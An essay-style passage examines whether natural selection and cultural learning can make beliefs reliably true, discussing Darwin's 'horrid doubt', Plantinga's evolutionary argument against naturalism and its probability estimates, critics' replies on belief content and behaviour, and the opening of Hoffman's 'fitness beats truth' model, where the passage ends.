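# Can evolution and cultural learning make a reasoning creature's beliefs reliably true?

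## The doubt about evolved minds and the reply from learning

Natural selection, the process by which inherited traits become more common when their bearers leave more offspring, shaped the human brain. Because selection is defined by reproduction, not truth, some philosophers conclude that people have less reason to trust their own minds than they suppose. Others conclude that a species that has lasted this long must be getting most things right. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasons for belief, though biologists, psychologists and anthropologists have all supplied evidence for it. An *evolutionary debunking argument* is an argument that the evolutionary origin of some beliefs takes away our reason to hold them. Some of these arguments concern only moral or religious beliefs, while the most ambitious concern every belief, including belief in evolution.

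### Darwin's letter

Writers on the subject often start from Charles Darwin's letter *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, written nine months before Darwin died. In it, Darwin thanked Graham for *The Creed of Science*, a book about what the new theories of energy and evolution meant for philosophy, theology and ethics. Darwin could not accept Graham's claim that the existence of natural laws implies purpose, but he admitted that the book expressed his own "inward conviction" that the universe is not the result of chance. Yet "the horrid doubt always arises", he wrote, whether the convictions of a mind descended from the minds of lower animals have any value. He asked whether anyone would "trust in the convictions of a monkey's mind", if a monkey has any convictions.

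Darwin's other writings make it hard to read the passage as a doubt about all human thought, though it looks like one on its own. Eight weeks later, in *To T. H. Farrer 28 August 1881*, Darwin returned to Graham's book and to the question of design in the universe, which he called insoluble because he could not put "much or any faith in the so-called intuitions of the human mind". In the same letter he wrote that it made one proud to see what science had achieved in fifty years. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), he repeats the doubt and applies it to the "grand conclusions" people draw about a First Cause. So he distrusted intuitions about ultimate questions but still trusted what he had found out about barnacles and coral reefs. Alvin Plantinga, the American philosopher who gave the general doubt its best-known modern form, accepts this reading. In a note in *Evolution versus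 Naturalism*, he credits two other philosophers with the point that Darwin probably had religious and philosophical convictions in mind, not everyday beliefs such as that the teapot is in the cupboard.

Graham immediately questioned whether Darwin was entitled to stop there. In his reply, *From William Graham* (before 5 August 1881), he allowed that there were all sorts of arguments against intuitions, such as that people do not agree about them as they do about what they see and hear. But he could not see that evolution added anything to these arguments. Surely, he argued, nobody thought evolution cast suspicion on human reasoning, which had developed in the same way and which animals share, so he saw no reason why it should make intuition suspect.

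Graham meant this as a defence of intuition, but it supports a wider doubt equally well. If descent from animals discredits our intuitions, it seems to discredit our reasoning too, and then the doubt covers everything. Arthur Balfour, later the British prime minister, had already extended the doubt that far in 1879, and he called the evolutionists' position "self-destructive". Oppy, in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, quotes his complaint that evolutionists infer their theory from certain basic beliefs and must then treat any basic belief as doubtful because of the theory.

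Darwin could have answered, though he does not in these letters, that experience can correct some beliefs more than others, even if they share an origin. A naturalist who is wrong about how a coral reef grows can find out by looking at one, but a person who is wrong about why there is a universe will probably never find out. Much of what follows depends on this difference.

### Behaviour and belief

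The general worry is easiest to see from the way biologists calculate. An organism's *fitness* is its expected success in surviving and reproducing. In the simplest models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* sets out, a type of organism that makes up a share p of the population and has fitness w will make up a share

p′ = p × w / w̄

of the next generation, where w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Suppose that half the population has a fitness of 1.1 and the other half a fitness of 1.0. The average is 1.05, and the fitter half grows from 50% to about 52.4% in one generation. It makes no difference to the sum whether the fitter half also has truer beliefs, unless having truer beliefs is what raised w. And a belief can raise w only by way of what the organism does: what it eats, what it runs from, whom it mates with.

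Selection, then, acts on behaviour, and a false belief can still lead to the right movement at the right time, while a true one can be useless. In a 1987 passage that Plantinga quotes, the philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote that the main job of a nervous system is to get the body parts where they should be, and that "truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost."

*Naturalism*, as Plantinga uses the word, is the view that there is no God or anything like God. This is a little stronger than atheism, since an atheist who believes in Hegel's Absolute would not count as a naturalist. A believer in God can suppose that God guided evolution to produce minds capable of knowledge, but a naturalist cannot. Plantinga argues that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution acquires a *defeater* for trust in human faculties, that is, learns something that makes it irrational to go on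 holding that trust as before. In his example, you believe that a man swims superbly because you know he is a lifeguard. Then you learn that he is Frisian and that 45 percent of Frisian lifeguards swim badly. He may well be an excellent swimmer, but you can no longer be confident of it just because he is a lifeguard. For the same reason, Cross points out in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, Plantinga's argument would show that nobody can rationally believe naturalism together with evolution, not that naturalism is false.

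The American logician W. V. O. Quine and the philosopher of science Karl Popper take the other side. Quine argued from what he called an innate spacing of qualities, a built-in sense of which things are alike. An animal that falls ill after eating a small red berry can expect trouble from the next red thing or from the next small thing, depending on its sense of likeness. If colour goes with poison and size does not, the animals that group by colour will outlive the rest, and if genes influence the grouping, it will spread. Plantinga, in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, quotes Quine's summary that creatures whose inductions (their expectations about new cases, drawn from past ones) keep turning out wrong show a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before they can breed. Plantinga attributes a bolder view to Popper, that since we have evolved and survived, we may be pretty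 sure our guesses about the world are mostly correct.

Quine's argument is good but limited to predictions about the kinds of things that kill or feed animals. Even there, according to *Evolution and truth*, an essay on the philosophy of biology blog Evolving Thoughts, evolution generally keeps whatever is viable enough relative to the competition, so inductions need only be good enough for the usual surroundings. Quine probably did not want much more than that. Hubálek (2025), in *On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism*, places him close to the pragmatists, for whom organisms cope with their environment and need not copy its deeper structure. Popper's boldness fits poorly with his own theory of how knowledge grows, in which people put forward conjectures and discard the ones that fail. That theory gives a reason for confidence only where failures are discovered. But it also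 suggests a possibility that Quine's joke leaves out, which is that a creature able to drop a bad guess need not die of it.

### Being right and being reliable

Both sides argue about whether human faculties are reliable. A way of forming beliefs, such as vision, memory, long division or asking a neighbour, is *reliable* if most of the beliefs it yields, or would yield in similar conditions, are true. Philosophers sometimes call this a good "truth-ratio". Adler (2005) cites the epistemologist William Alston's definition, on which a belief has a reliable source if that source "can be depended upon generally to form true rather than false beliefs".

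The words "or would yield" matter a great deal. Plantinga gives the example of a thermometer stuck at 72 degrees Fahrenheit in San Diego, where the temperature happens to stay at 72. Every reading is right, but the thermometer is useless because it would still read 72 if the temperature dropped to freezing.

The same thing could happen in an animal. Suppose a population is born believing that water lies to the east, and in its home valley it does. Every generation is right, but nothing in the animals responds to where the water is, so they would keep the belief if they moved to a valley where water lay to the west. A count of true beliefs at one time and place therefore cannot establish reliability, which also depends on what the creatures would have believed if the facts had been different. How different is a matter of judgement, and Plantinga himself says the relevant respects are hard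 to specify. The same test applies to anyone who takes a true belief from a parent. If the parents would have taught it whatever the facts were, the child's belief is true but not reliably so.

A truth-ratio also leaves out how much a creature knows. Someone with ten thousand beliefs, seven thousand of them true, knows far more than someone with only three beliefs, all true, but has a lower ratio. Avoiding falsehoods and possessing truths are separate aims, and they can conflict, since the quickest way to avoid falsehoods is to give up every belief that might be false. This matters for claims about whole populations, because a people could go from mostly false beliefs to mostly true ones by forgetting many of their errors, without learning anything new.

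A creature can have one reliable faculty and still hold many false beliefs. Suppose someone has 600 beliefs from eyesight, 95% of them true, and 400 beliefs about hidden causes, 20% of them true. Then 650 of the 1,000 beliefs are true, so "mostly true" is correct about the total but badly misleading about the 400. Oppy thinks human reliability is uneven in just this way, because evolved vision does well with medium-sized objects that stand still or move slowly, but nobody should expect human judgement to do as well in philosophy, politics or religion. In a population, people also copy beliefs from one another. If a hundred villagers take one false belief from one elder, the village holds a hundred false beliefs but has, in a sense, made one mistake. Whether the villagers' beliefs are true therefore depends on whom they listen to as well as on how well they see and reason.

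### Three processes that can improve beliefs

Selection on genes is the slowest of the three. It changes brains and senses over many generations, and only through differences in how many offspring organisms leave. It mostly produces dispositions to form beliefs, such as a readiness to link sickness with the last thing eaten.

Learning within one life is much faster than natural selection. An animal that gets sick from red berries can stop treating them as food the same afternoon, with no change in its genes. Learning can even change the traits that selection supplied. A passage from Quine's essay "Natural Kinds", reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), describes a sense of similarity that starts as an inborn animal trait, changes as a person matures, and eventually gives way to standards of similarity taken from scientific theory. Quine says only that this change "perhaps"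 makes for more dependable prediction.

The third process is transmission between lives, in which the contents of beliefs pass from one person to another. *Social learning* is learning from other individuals by watching them, copying them or being taught by them. Over enough time, it can produce *cumulative culture*, which is knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one individual could work out alone. Evolving Thoughts remarks under the Quine passage that biology passes on dispositions to form beliefs, whereas in science each generation passes on actual beliefs.

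An argument about one of these processes does not carry over to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the study of how cognitive mechanisms evolved from the study of how theories and ideas change, and says that either could succeed even if the other failed. For example, selection might have given us reliable eyesight but left us with unreliable traditions, or the reverse.

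Cultural transmission also gives us reason to be wary. When modellers apply the idea of fitness to culture, they replace birth and death with the probability that people pass a belief on and the probability that they reject it. People may often pass on a false belief and rarely reject it, so a similar worry to the one about genes applies to culture. Darwin noticed this in the *Autobiography*, where he suggested that constant teaching might make it as hard for children to throw off belief in God as it is for a monkey to throw off its fear of snakes. At least in this passage, he treated handing beliefs down to the young as another reason for distrust.

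### The reply

The reply from learning and culture concedes that selection may have given our ancestors minds fitted for survival and little else, and that most of their beliefs may have been false. They could still notice some of their failures, such as when a berry made them ill or an expected herd did not come, and correct the beliefs responsible within a lifetime. Teaching then lets the next generation start from the corrected beliefs and correct others. As long as each generation corrects more beliefs than it spoils or loses in passing them on, the share of true beliefs will rise. A population could therefore go from mostly false beliefs to mostly true ones with no change in its genes, and without selection ever having favoured truth as such. One version of the reply adds that there is a tipping point in learning or in faithful copying, above which beliefs come to be mostly true and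 below which they come to be mostly false.

The reply from learning rests partly on several factual assumptions that could be false. The first is that evolved minds can tell at least some failures from successes. If a creature could act well while being wrong about nearly everything, including whether its last prediction came true, it could never begin to correct its beliefs. Thought experiments and estimates of probability bear on whether such a creature is possible or likely, and evolutionary models bear on when accurate perception is a net advantage. The reply also assumes that learners correct errors faster than they lose knowledge. Mathematical models can show what rates this would require, and laboratory experiments can measure how information changes as it passes along a chain of learners, each learning from the one before.

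The reply from learning also assumes that people correct their beliefs for truth and not merely for usefulness. The best evidence on this point comes from field studies and history, where a practice may work for centuries while the explanation for it is wrong. Science is the hardest test for both sides, because it deals with matters remote from anything that helped an ancestor survive. A thoroughgoing doubter can reject all of this evidence because the people who gathered it used the very minds in question. More data of the same kind will not move that doubter, so any answer to the objection must come from philosophy.

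## Thought experiments and probability estimates: does selection ignore truth?

A creature can learn from its mistakes only if they sometimes cause it trouble. Plantinga argues, in effect, that evolution gives us no reason to expect false beliefs to cause trouble. He states this as a claim about probability. Let R be the proposition that our cognitive faculties are reliable, N be naturalism, and E be the proposition that our faculties arose by the processes evolutionary biologists describe. Plantinga argues that P(R | N and E), the probability of R given N and E, is either low or *inscrutable*, meaning that nobody can tell what it is.

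### The imagined population

Plantinga asks about creatures much like us on a planet much like Earth, so that our good opinion of ourselves doesn't influence the estimate. They form beliefs, reason and change their minds, and they evolved without God's guidance. Their survival shows that they behave adaptively, in ways that help them survive and reproduce. Whether it also shows that their beliefs are mostly true depends on how those beliefs relate to their behaviour, and he finds four possibilities.

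Perhaps nerve impulses move the creatures' muscles, and their beliefs are by-products that have no effect on their behaviour. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. Or perhaps a belief does cause behaviour, but only through its physical properties, such as which neurons fire and how fast, and never through its *content*, which is what the creature believes. Plantinga calls this semantic epiphenomenalism. A third possibility is that content does affect behaviour, but harmfully, so that the creatures would be better off without beliefs. The fourth is the common-sense view that content affects behaviour and the behaviour is adaptive.

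If the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, selection cannot favour true contents over false ones, and Plantinga puts the chance of reliable faculties in that case at about 0.2. He considers it very unlikely that beliefs are harmful, which leaves the common-sense view. His best-known example is meant to weaken the expectation that, on this view, successful behaviour is good evidence of true belief.

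Plantinga imagines Paul, a prehistoric hominid who needs to run from an approaching tiger. Paul will run if he wants to live and believes that the tiger wants to eat him. But he will also run if he takes the tiger for a big friendly cat, wants to stroke it, and believes that running away is how to do so. Or he may run because he believes he is in a race and the tiger's appearance is the starting signal. Many combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same action, and in many of them the belief is false. Plantinga concedes that it is harder to see how most of Paul's beliefs could be false and still serve him well, but he suggests that the error might be systematic. If Paul thinks that every plant and animal is a witch, and thinks of each one only as this witch or that witch, then nearly all his beliefs about them are false, though he still runs from the dangerous ones.

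Plantinga then combines the estimates. To be generous, he allows a 0.9 chance of reliable faculties if content causes adaptive behaviour. He puts the chance that content does so at 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for the possibility that content does nothing:

P(R | N and E) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

He calls an exact calculation "laughable" and offers these figures only as vague estimates, but they still show which estimate matters most. If we swap the 0.3 and the 0.7, so that content probably does affect behaviour, the answer rises to 0.69. The low figure therefore depends little on the example of Paul and almost entirely on the claim that, for a naturalist, content probably has no effect. Plantinga makes this claim because nearly all naturalists are materialists, for whom a belief is a structure of neurons, and he thinks the same structure would have moved the same muscles whatever its content.

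Even the 0.2 is open to question. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, point out that two traits can occur together even if neither causes the other. Anaemia and resistance to malaria occur together in some human populations because one gene produces both. If the same neural events produce both a creature's beliefs and its actions, true beliefs might likewise accompany successful actions. Fitelson and Sober claim only that nobody can tell in advance whether this is likely. They note that Plantinga himself came to call the probability inscrutable in this case.

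### When truth makes no difference

The philosopher Paul Draper objected that a sensible naturalist can accept that content causes behaviour. In *Against "Sensible" Naturalism*, Plantinga (2007) grants this for the sake of argument and tries to show that it does not help the naturalist. He imagines the first creature ever to have a belief, say an early member of *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. Some physical property of the worm's nervous system makes it move adaptively and also gives a structure in that system its content, some proposition Q. Selection preserves the property because of the movement it causes. He sees no reason to think that Q is true. Q need not even concern the worm's surroundings, just as someone asleep may believe that he is climbing a rock face in Yosemite. Plantinga therefore puts the chance that Q is true at about one half, and he says the same of every later belief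 in every later species.

He does allow that survival is evidence of what he calls *indicators*, internal states that vary with the surroundings and control the muscles. A frog that catches flies has them, and the human body has them for blood pressure and temperature, though people usually have no beliefs about either. A creature sharing a bathtub with an alligator will jump out if its indicators work properly, even if it believes it is sitting under a tree eating mangoes.

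This is much more radical than the story of Paul, whose beliefs were false but still explained why he ran. A belief about mangoes does not explain why anyone would leap out of a bath.

### A thousand beliefs

Plantinga next supposes that a creature has 1,000 beliefs, each with a 0.5 chance of being true, independently of the others. He takes reliability to require that at least three quarters of them are true. The number of true beliefs then behaves like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Writing C(1000, k) for the number of ways to choose k beliefs out of 1,000, we get

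P(at least 750 true) = [C(1000, 750) + C(1000, 751) + … + C(1000, 1000)] × 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹

which agrees with his figure of less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

This startling number depends completely on the assumption that each belief has a 0.5 chance of being true. If the chance is 0.7, the probability that at least 750 are true is about 3 in 10,000. If it is 0.8, the probability is above 99.9%. With so many independent beliefs, the share that are true will almost certainly be close to the chance for each one, so the result reflects little more than whether we assumed a chance above or below three quarters.

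Independence matters just as much. Suppose we think the creature's faculties are equally likely to yield 90% true beliefs or 10%. Any single belief still has a 0.5 chance of being true. But the probability that at least 750 are true is now about one half, because that is the probability that the faculties are the good ones. Beliefs from the same faculty are usually true or false together to some extent. If an animal sees one rock correctly, for example, it will probably see the next one correctly too.

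Plantinga anticipates this and says that P(R | N and E) cannot exceed one half even if the beliefs are as dependent as they can be. That is slightly wrong, because the ceiling is two thirds. Each belief still has a 0.5 chance of being true if there is a two-thirds chance that exactly 750 beliefs, chosen at random, are true and a one-third chance that none are. The correction hardly matters, since two thirds is not very reassuring either. Dropping independence matters more, because we go from being nearly certain that the creature is unreliable to not knowing whether it is.

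*Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?* (Marques Segundo, 2023) makes a similar objection. It describes a historian who discovers that an obscure mathematician supposedly proved ten theorems. The historian knows nothing else about him, so he gives each proof a 0.5 chance of being correct, multiplies, and gets a chance of about 0.001 that all ten are correct. He concludes, without checking any of the proofs, that the mathematician was unreliable. The analogy is a little unfair to Plantinga, who requires only that three quarters of the beliefs be true, but a fairer version has the same fault. At 0.5 each, the chance that at least eight of the ten proofs are correct is about 5%, and knowing nothing about a mathematician doesn't justify being 95% sure that he was unreliable.

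Marques Segundo also asks what the 0.5 is a probability of. Let p be the proposition that a predator is near, and let Bp mean that the creature believes it. Perhaps predators are near half the time, so that P(p) = 0.5. But reliability depends on how probable p is *given that the creature believes it*, and for that we need Bayes's theorem:

P(p | Bp) = P(Bp | p) × P(p) / [P(Bp | p) × P(p) + P(Bp | not-p) × P(not-p)]

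Suppose the creature forms the belief 95% of the time when there is a predator and 5% of the time when there is not. Then P(p | Bp) is 0.95. It stays at 0.5 only if the creature is equally likely to form the belief whether or not there is a predator, which would make its predator detector worthless. Marques Segundo concludes that Plantinga assumed the unreliability he was trying to prove.

The accusation seems too strong, because Plantinga does give a reason for the 0.5. He says the truth of a belief makes no difference to whether it is adaptive, so selection could not have favored true beliefs. If that reason is good, we have grounds to doubt the creature's faculties before we count its beliefs, and the calculation does not make up for the reason if it is bad.

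### What selection had to work with

Marques Segundo's other main objection is that the story leaves out variation, which selection needs. Plantinga imagines a population in which everyone's beliefs are true half the time. If instead some members form more than 90% true beliefs, some 50%, and some fewer, the fact that an unreliable creature *could* be the fittest is no longer enough to show that reliable belief probably did not evolve. A colour-blind animal could also be the fittest in its population, but nobody concludes from this that colour vision probably did not evolve.

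Marques Segundo thinks Plantinga needs what biologists call an optimality model. The modeller lists the strategies available to the organisms, the constraints on them (the energy a bigger brain uses, for example) and the fitness payoff of each strategy, then works out which does best. Neither Plantinga nor Marques Segundo gives any payoffs, and Marques Segundo says he is not trying to show that P(R | N and E) is high. Researchers have built such models for perception, and the results depend heavily on the payoffs the researchers assume.

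Fitelson and Sober also argue that selection acts only on the variants that exist, not on all the ones we can conceive of. Zebras don't shoot lions with machine guns, though this would probably work better than running away, because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor for the same point. Someone who thinks selection favored beliefs about trees and beliefs about witch-trees equally needs a reason to suppose our ancestors had both kinds, and Fitelson and Sober doubt that anyone can supply one.

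These objections work well against Paul but less well against the worm. If truth makes no difference to behaviour, creatures can differ greatly in reliability without differing in fitness, and selection will not favour the more reliable ones. Fitelson and Sober have a partial answer. They read Patricia Churchland's remark that truth "takes the hindmost" as a claim about conditional probability: once we know what behaviour a set of beliefs produces, learning whether the beliefs are true does not change the probability that they will spread. True beliefs could still be more likely to spread than false ones, because they might tend to produce adaptive behaviour. Similarly, once we know that a storm is coming, a barometer reading does not change the probability of rain, but low readings and rain still go together. So we need to know whether false beliefs can produce adaptive behaviour equally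 well, and can keep doing so.

### Can false beliefs keep working?

The British philosopher Stephen Law agrees that any one adaptive action is compatible with many false beliefs. But he thinks this shows very little, because creatures mostly inherit ways of forming beliefs rather than particular beliefs. In *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, he asks what desires could make an unreliable way of forming beliefs adaptive in one case after another.

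His example is a hominid who reasons counter-inductively, always expecting the opposite of what he has observed. He has seen that hominids who eat stay alive and those who stop eating die, so he concludes that eating will kill him. This false belief does no harm if he wants to die, because then he will try to eat. But he has also seen that hominids who hunt and gather get food and those who do not go without, so he concludes that he will get food by staying at home. The same desire to die now leads him to stay at home, expecting to eat, and he starves.

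Perception gives similar results. If an animal's eyes err at random, no fixed set of desires will help it. If it always sees a rabbit where there is a tiger, a fear of rabbits might save it. But Law uses a thought experiment to show that false beliefs that work in one situation can fail in another. A group of hominids must reach food past a narrow ledge with a poisonous snake on it, so one has to distract the snake while another leaps over it. Law invents false beliefs that would produce roughly the right movements, such as beliefs about walking along a white line and receiving a tickling stick from a little man. The next day the food is across a ravine, and the group needs to lay a tree trunk over the gap, but the same beliefs would send everyone over the edge.

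Lemos (2003), in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology*, quotes a story with the same moral by Evan Fales, another critic of Plantinga. A caveman, Freddy, is carrying a heavy rock that he believes to be light and soft. He nearly steps on a puff adder. Since he also believes that light, soft things kill adders, he drops the rock on it and survives. Then a warthog charges. Freddy believes that dancing on something light deters warthogs, so he gets up on the rock and dances. Valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only when its premises are true, so Freddy would need to be lucky again every time he combined two of his false beliefs. William Ramsey, who also replied to Plantinga, likewise argues that truth gives an advantage to creatures whose beliefs guide what they do.

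Law and Fales seem right that Paul could not go on like this for long. Their argument is strongest for creatures that combine their beliefs and act in new situations, which are also those best able to learn. A creature with one fixed response to tigers could survive with almost any belief about them.

But neither argument answers the witch example. In a reply that Lemos also quotes, Plantinga describes a tribe who believe that God created everything and who can refer to things only as "the tree creature" or "the tiger creature". When they say that the tiger creature is dangerous, they mean that there is exactly one created tiger there and that it is dangerous. If there is no God, all such beliefs are false, but the tribe still runs from tigers. Its members can also reason as well as we do, because they make the same mistake in every premise and conclusion and it never changes how they act.

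Lemos doubts that early humans thought in such terms. He thinks their beliefs were more like "that's dangerous" and "that's food", which involve no theology. This is plausible, but it is a guess, since early humans left no record of their thoughts. The tribe also gets a lot right, which may matter more. Its members can tell tigers from trees and dangerous animals from harmless ones, and if they gave up one belief about creation, they could replace thousands of false beliefs with true ones. Counting the false beliefs one by one therefore greatly overstates the tribe's ignorance.

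The example is still a difficulty for the reply from learning, because experience can correct an error only if the error makes some difference to what people do or expect. The tribe's belief that tigers are God's creatures makes no such difference, so the tribe won't learn that it is false from a failed hunt or a poisonous berry.

### How beliefs get their content

The worm example needs a different answer, because there Plantinga claims that a creature's beliefs need have nothing to do with its surroundings. Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, replies that this ignores a conceptual link between content and behaviour. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, quote his example. Suppose a structure in a person, combined with a strong desire for water, typically makes them walk five miles south. Then the content of that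 structure is quite probably that there is water five miles south, and is unlikely to be that there is water five miles north. Law thinks this holds even if beliefs are made of soul-stuff, and even if content as such causes nothing.

If he is right, the creature in the bathtub is not a real possibility, at least as a normal case. It sees alligators, leaps away from them and avoids the places where they live, so nothing about it would make its belief a belief about mangoes.

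Boudry and Vlerick think that Plantinga treats the contents of beliefs as labels that one could stick on any neural state. They compare him to someone who swaps the labels on a calculator's 3 and 4 keys, sees that the circuits still work as before, and concludes that the keys would do the same thing if they had different meanings. But a key stands for 3 because of how it connects to the rest of the machine, whatever is printed on it.

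They also accuse him of conflating two questions. The first is whether a neural state would have had the same effects if its content had been different. They argue that this question makes no sense for a physicalist, because a difference in content requires a physical difference. The second is whether the state would have had the same effects if its content had been false. The answer is yes, but this does not help Plantinga, because the truth of a belief can still make a great difference to whether the behavior it causes is adaptive. A hominid who believes that a mushroom is harmless will eat it whether or not the belief is true, but if it is false, he will be poisoned.

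Boudry and Vlerick also answer the point about indicators, with an argument they call path dependence. Bacteria thrive without beliefs, so survival does not require true beliefs, but an animal that steers by its beliefs may still need true ones. In the same way, most organisms live well without wings, but wings are vital to most birds because their ancestors took up flying.

The link between content and behaviour may not show that a creature's beliefs are reliably true. Boudry and Vlerick admit contrived exceptions, such as a person who believes that the water is to the north but whose sense of direction is reversed. Plantinga's reply to Fales is a more serious objection. According to Lemos, Fales argued that a mental state represents heat because heat causes it in the right way, so a creature's beliefs will be about the things around it. Plantinga answered that a belief can be about a tree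 and still be false, as when someone mistakes a beech for an elm. A defender of Plantinga could add that the link is an extra hypothesis, which naturalism does not make probable, and that any version of it that is obviously true is too weak to make reliable faculties probable.

Calling the link an extra hypothesis seems odd, since it is a claim about what it takes to believe something and should hold whether or not there is a God. But the complaint about weakness is partly right, because the link rules out the mango tree case but not the cases of the beech taken for an elm or the tribe and its tiger creatures.

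### Tracking truth and being reliable

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, argue that the contrast between selection for truth and selection for fitness is confused. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a hind leg. The signal is quiet, and other frogs can detect it in noisy places. Either advantage could explain why it evolved, and the second is more likely, since leg-waving has evolved several times in frogs that live by noisy streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether it evolved because it works in noisy places or because it enhances fitness, since working in noisy places is *how* it enhances fitness. In the same way, forming true beliefs may be how a brain enhances fitness.

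Wilkins and Griffiths think the human brain very probably evolved to track truth. It makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, so selection would have shrunk it if it did nothing useful, and it is hard to see what basic use it could have other than tracking truth. They explain most of people's systematic mistakes by the extra resources needed to avoid them and by trade-offs between kinds of error. For example, an animal can miss fewer predators only by having more false alarms. On their account, organisms track truth optimally when they get "as much relevant truth as they can afford".

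They call any argument from practical success to true belief a "Milvian bridge", after the battle in 312 that Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true. They think such an argument works for common-sense beliefs, such as that one has a body and that other people exist, but not for religious beliefs, because none of the leading accounts of how religion evolved relies on religious beliefs being true.

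Boucher (2020), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*, accepts nearly all of this but argues that the threat remains. As much truth as an organism's resources allow may not be very much. Consider an animal that believes there is a predator whenever it hears a rustle. If nineteen rustles in twenty are only the wind, 95% of these beliefs are false. Even so, the system exists because it is sometimes right about predators, and its function is to detect them, just as a sperm's function is to fertilise an egg although hardly any do. Boucher also discusses the psychologist John Garcia's experiments, in which rats ate food with a distinctive taste, received radiation that made them ill, and then avoided that taste. In the wild, where rats fall ill for many reasons, many and perhaps most of the connections they draw between food and illness will be wrong.

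So the brain might have evolved to track truth and still produce mostly false beliefs. Boucher also mentions cases that do not look like truth-tracking. People commonly overrate their abilities, for example, and the confidence this gives them may help them whether or not it is accurate. His solution is to take everyday beliefs as known from the start and use evolution only to explain how we came to have them. Whether a doubter must accept that starting point is a separate dispute.

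Boucher is right that having a function does not imply performing it well, but the predator detector is an unusual case because missing a predator is so much worse than fleeing from the wind. An animal that flees also needs to know where its burrow is and what stands in the way, and it is unlikely to survive if it is wrong about those things nineteen times in twenty. It would be better to assess each kind of belief separately, and Fitelson and Sober recommend dividing R into R₁, R₂ and so on, each stating how reliable we are about one subject. Like Oppy, they would not be surprised by low figures for philosophy and religion, and they add theoretical science. They also warn against expecting a good theory to make many such claims jointly probable. A theory that gives each of 500 independent findings a probability of 0.99 gives all of them together a probability of less than 1%.

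### What evolution cannot settle by itself

Another difficulty with the predator detector is that it is unclear what the animal believes when it hears a rustle and runs. It may believe that there is a predator, which is nearly always false, or only that there might be one, which is nearly always true. It runs either way, so we can't tell from how often it survives which it believes, or whether it is reliable.

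Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, argues that this dependence is general, and that any explanation of how the struggle for survival led to reliable beliefs must rely on some claims about how physical states get their contents. He imagines creatures that survive only if they get into a cave. A boulder with a traffic light on it blocks the entrance, and the boulder moves only for a creature that utters "red" when the light is red, "green" when it is green and "yellow" when it is yellow. Selection will favour creatures that give the right signals. If uttering "red" had instead opened the cave when the light was green, Dogramaci thinks selection still would not have favoured creatures that misreport the colour, because "red" would then have *meant* green. He thinks that any plausible theory of content will connect accuracy with success in roughly this way, which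 would make selection for success also selection for accuracy.

Dogramaci does not see this as a weakness, but he accepts a consequence that some people will find hard to believe. In another of his examples, the boulder moves for any creature that says "open sesame", whatever the conditions, and he counts this signal as accurate too. He uses this example as a model for basic moral beliefs, such as the belief that we ought to care for our children. He argues that evolution explains our reliability about morality just as well as it explains our reliability about what we see. Anyone who thinks this makes moral knowledge too easy has some reason to wonder whether the same assumption makes perceptual knowledge too easy.

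Plantinga also relies on an assumption about content. He says the worm's first belief is as likely to be false as true, but this follows only if nothing about how beliefs get their contents favours true ones, and he has no theory of content that implies this. He correctly points out that naturalism does not guarantee that true beliefs are favoured, but the lack of a guarantee does not make the probability one half. So neither he nor his critics can get a value for P(R | N and E) from evolutionary biology alone.

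The examples support a more limited conclusion. If a false belief would make a creature act differently than the true one would, a creature that reasons and keeps meeting new situations will sometimes be harmed by its mistake. Selection can then act against whatever produced the mistake, and a creature that notices the harm can correct the belief sooner. If the false belief leads to exactly the same actions and expectations as the true one, neither process can remove it. This may be the case for beliefs about witches and creation, and for many beliefs about hidden causes, unless someone thinks of a test where the false belief and the true one predict different results.

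## Evolutionary models: when selection favours accurate minds

Plantinga and his critics mostly leave payoffs out of their arguments, but perception researchers have built models that include them. The best-known result seems to support the doubters. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection drives accurate perception to extinction. In his *interface theory of perception*, what we see is like a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be far apart on the disk, but showing their real locations on the screen would only distract the user. Hoffman thinks even space and time may be convenient fictions of this kind.

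*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) rejects the theory but explains its appeal with an imaginary frog. The frog's eggs hatch only in pools that are neither too salty nor too fresh. Very salty and very fresh pools are equally bad for laying, so the frog would do well if they looked the same to it and the pools in between looked different. It would then perceive how good the water is for its eggs rather than how salty it is.

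### The theorem

Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and two colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). Their model has a set W of world states, such as the possible amounts of food in a territory, and a finite set X of percepts. Each state has a prior, the probability that the creature gives it before perceiving anything. A *perceptual map* takes each state to the percept it causes or, if perception is noisy, to a probability for each percept. Several states can cause the same percept, so the creature usually can't tell for certain which state it faces. A fitness function f gives the payoff of each state. The creature knows f, the priors and the map.

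Two creatures now compete for territories, each of which they know only through a percept. One uses the "truth" strategy. For each percept it uses Bayes's theorem to find the most probable world state, treats that state as the actual one, and chooses the territory whose supposed state pays best. The other uses the "fitness-only" strategy. It never settles on one state, but calculates the average payoff of each percept x,

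F(x) = Σ f(w) × P(w | x),

where the sum runs over all states w, and it chooses the territory with the highest average.

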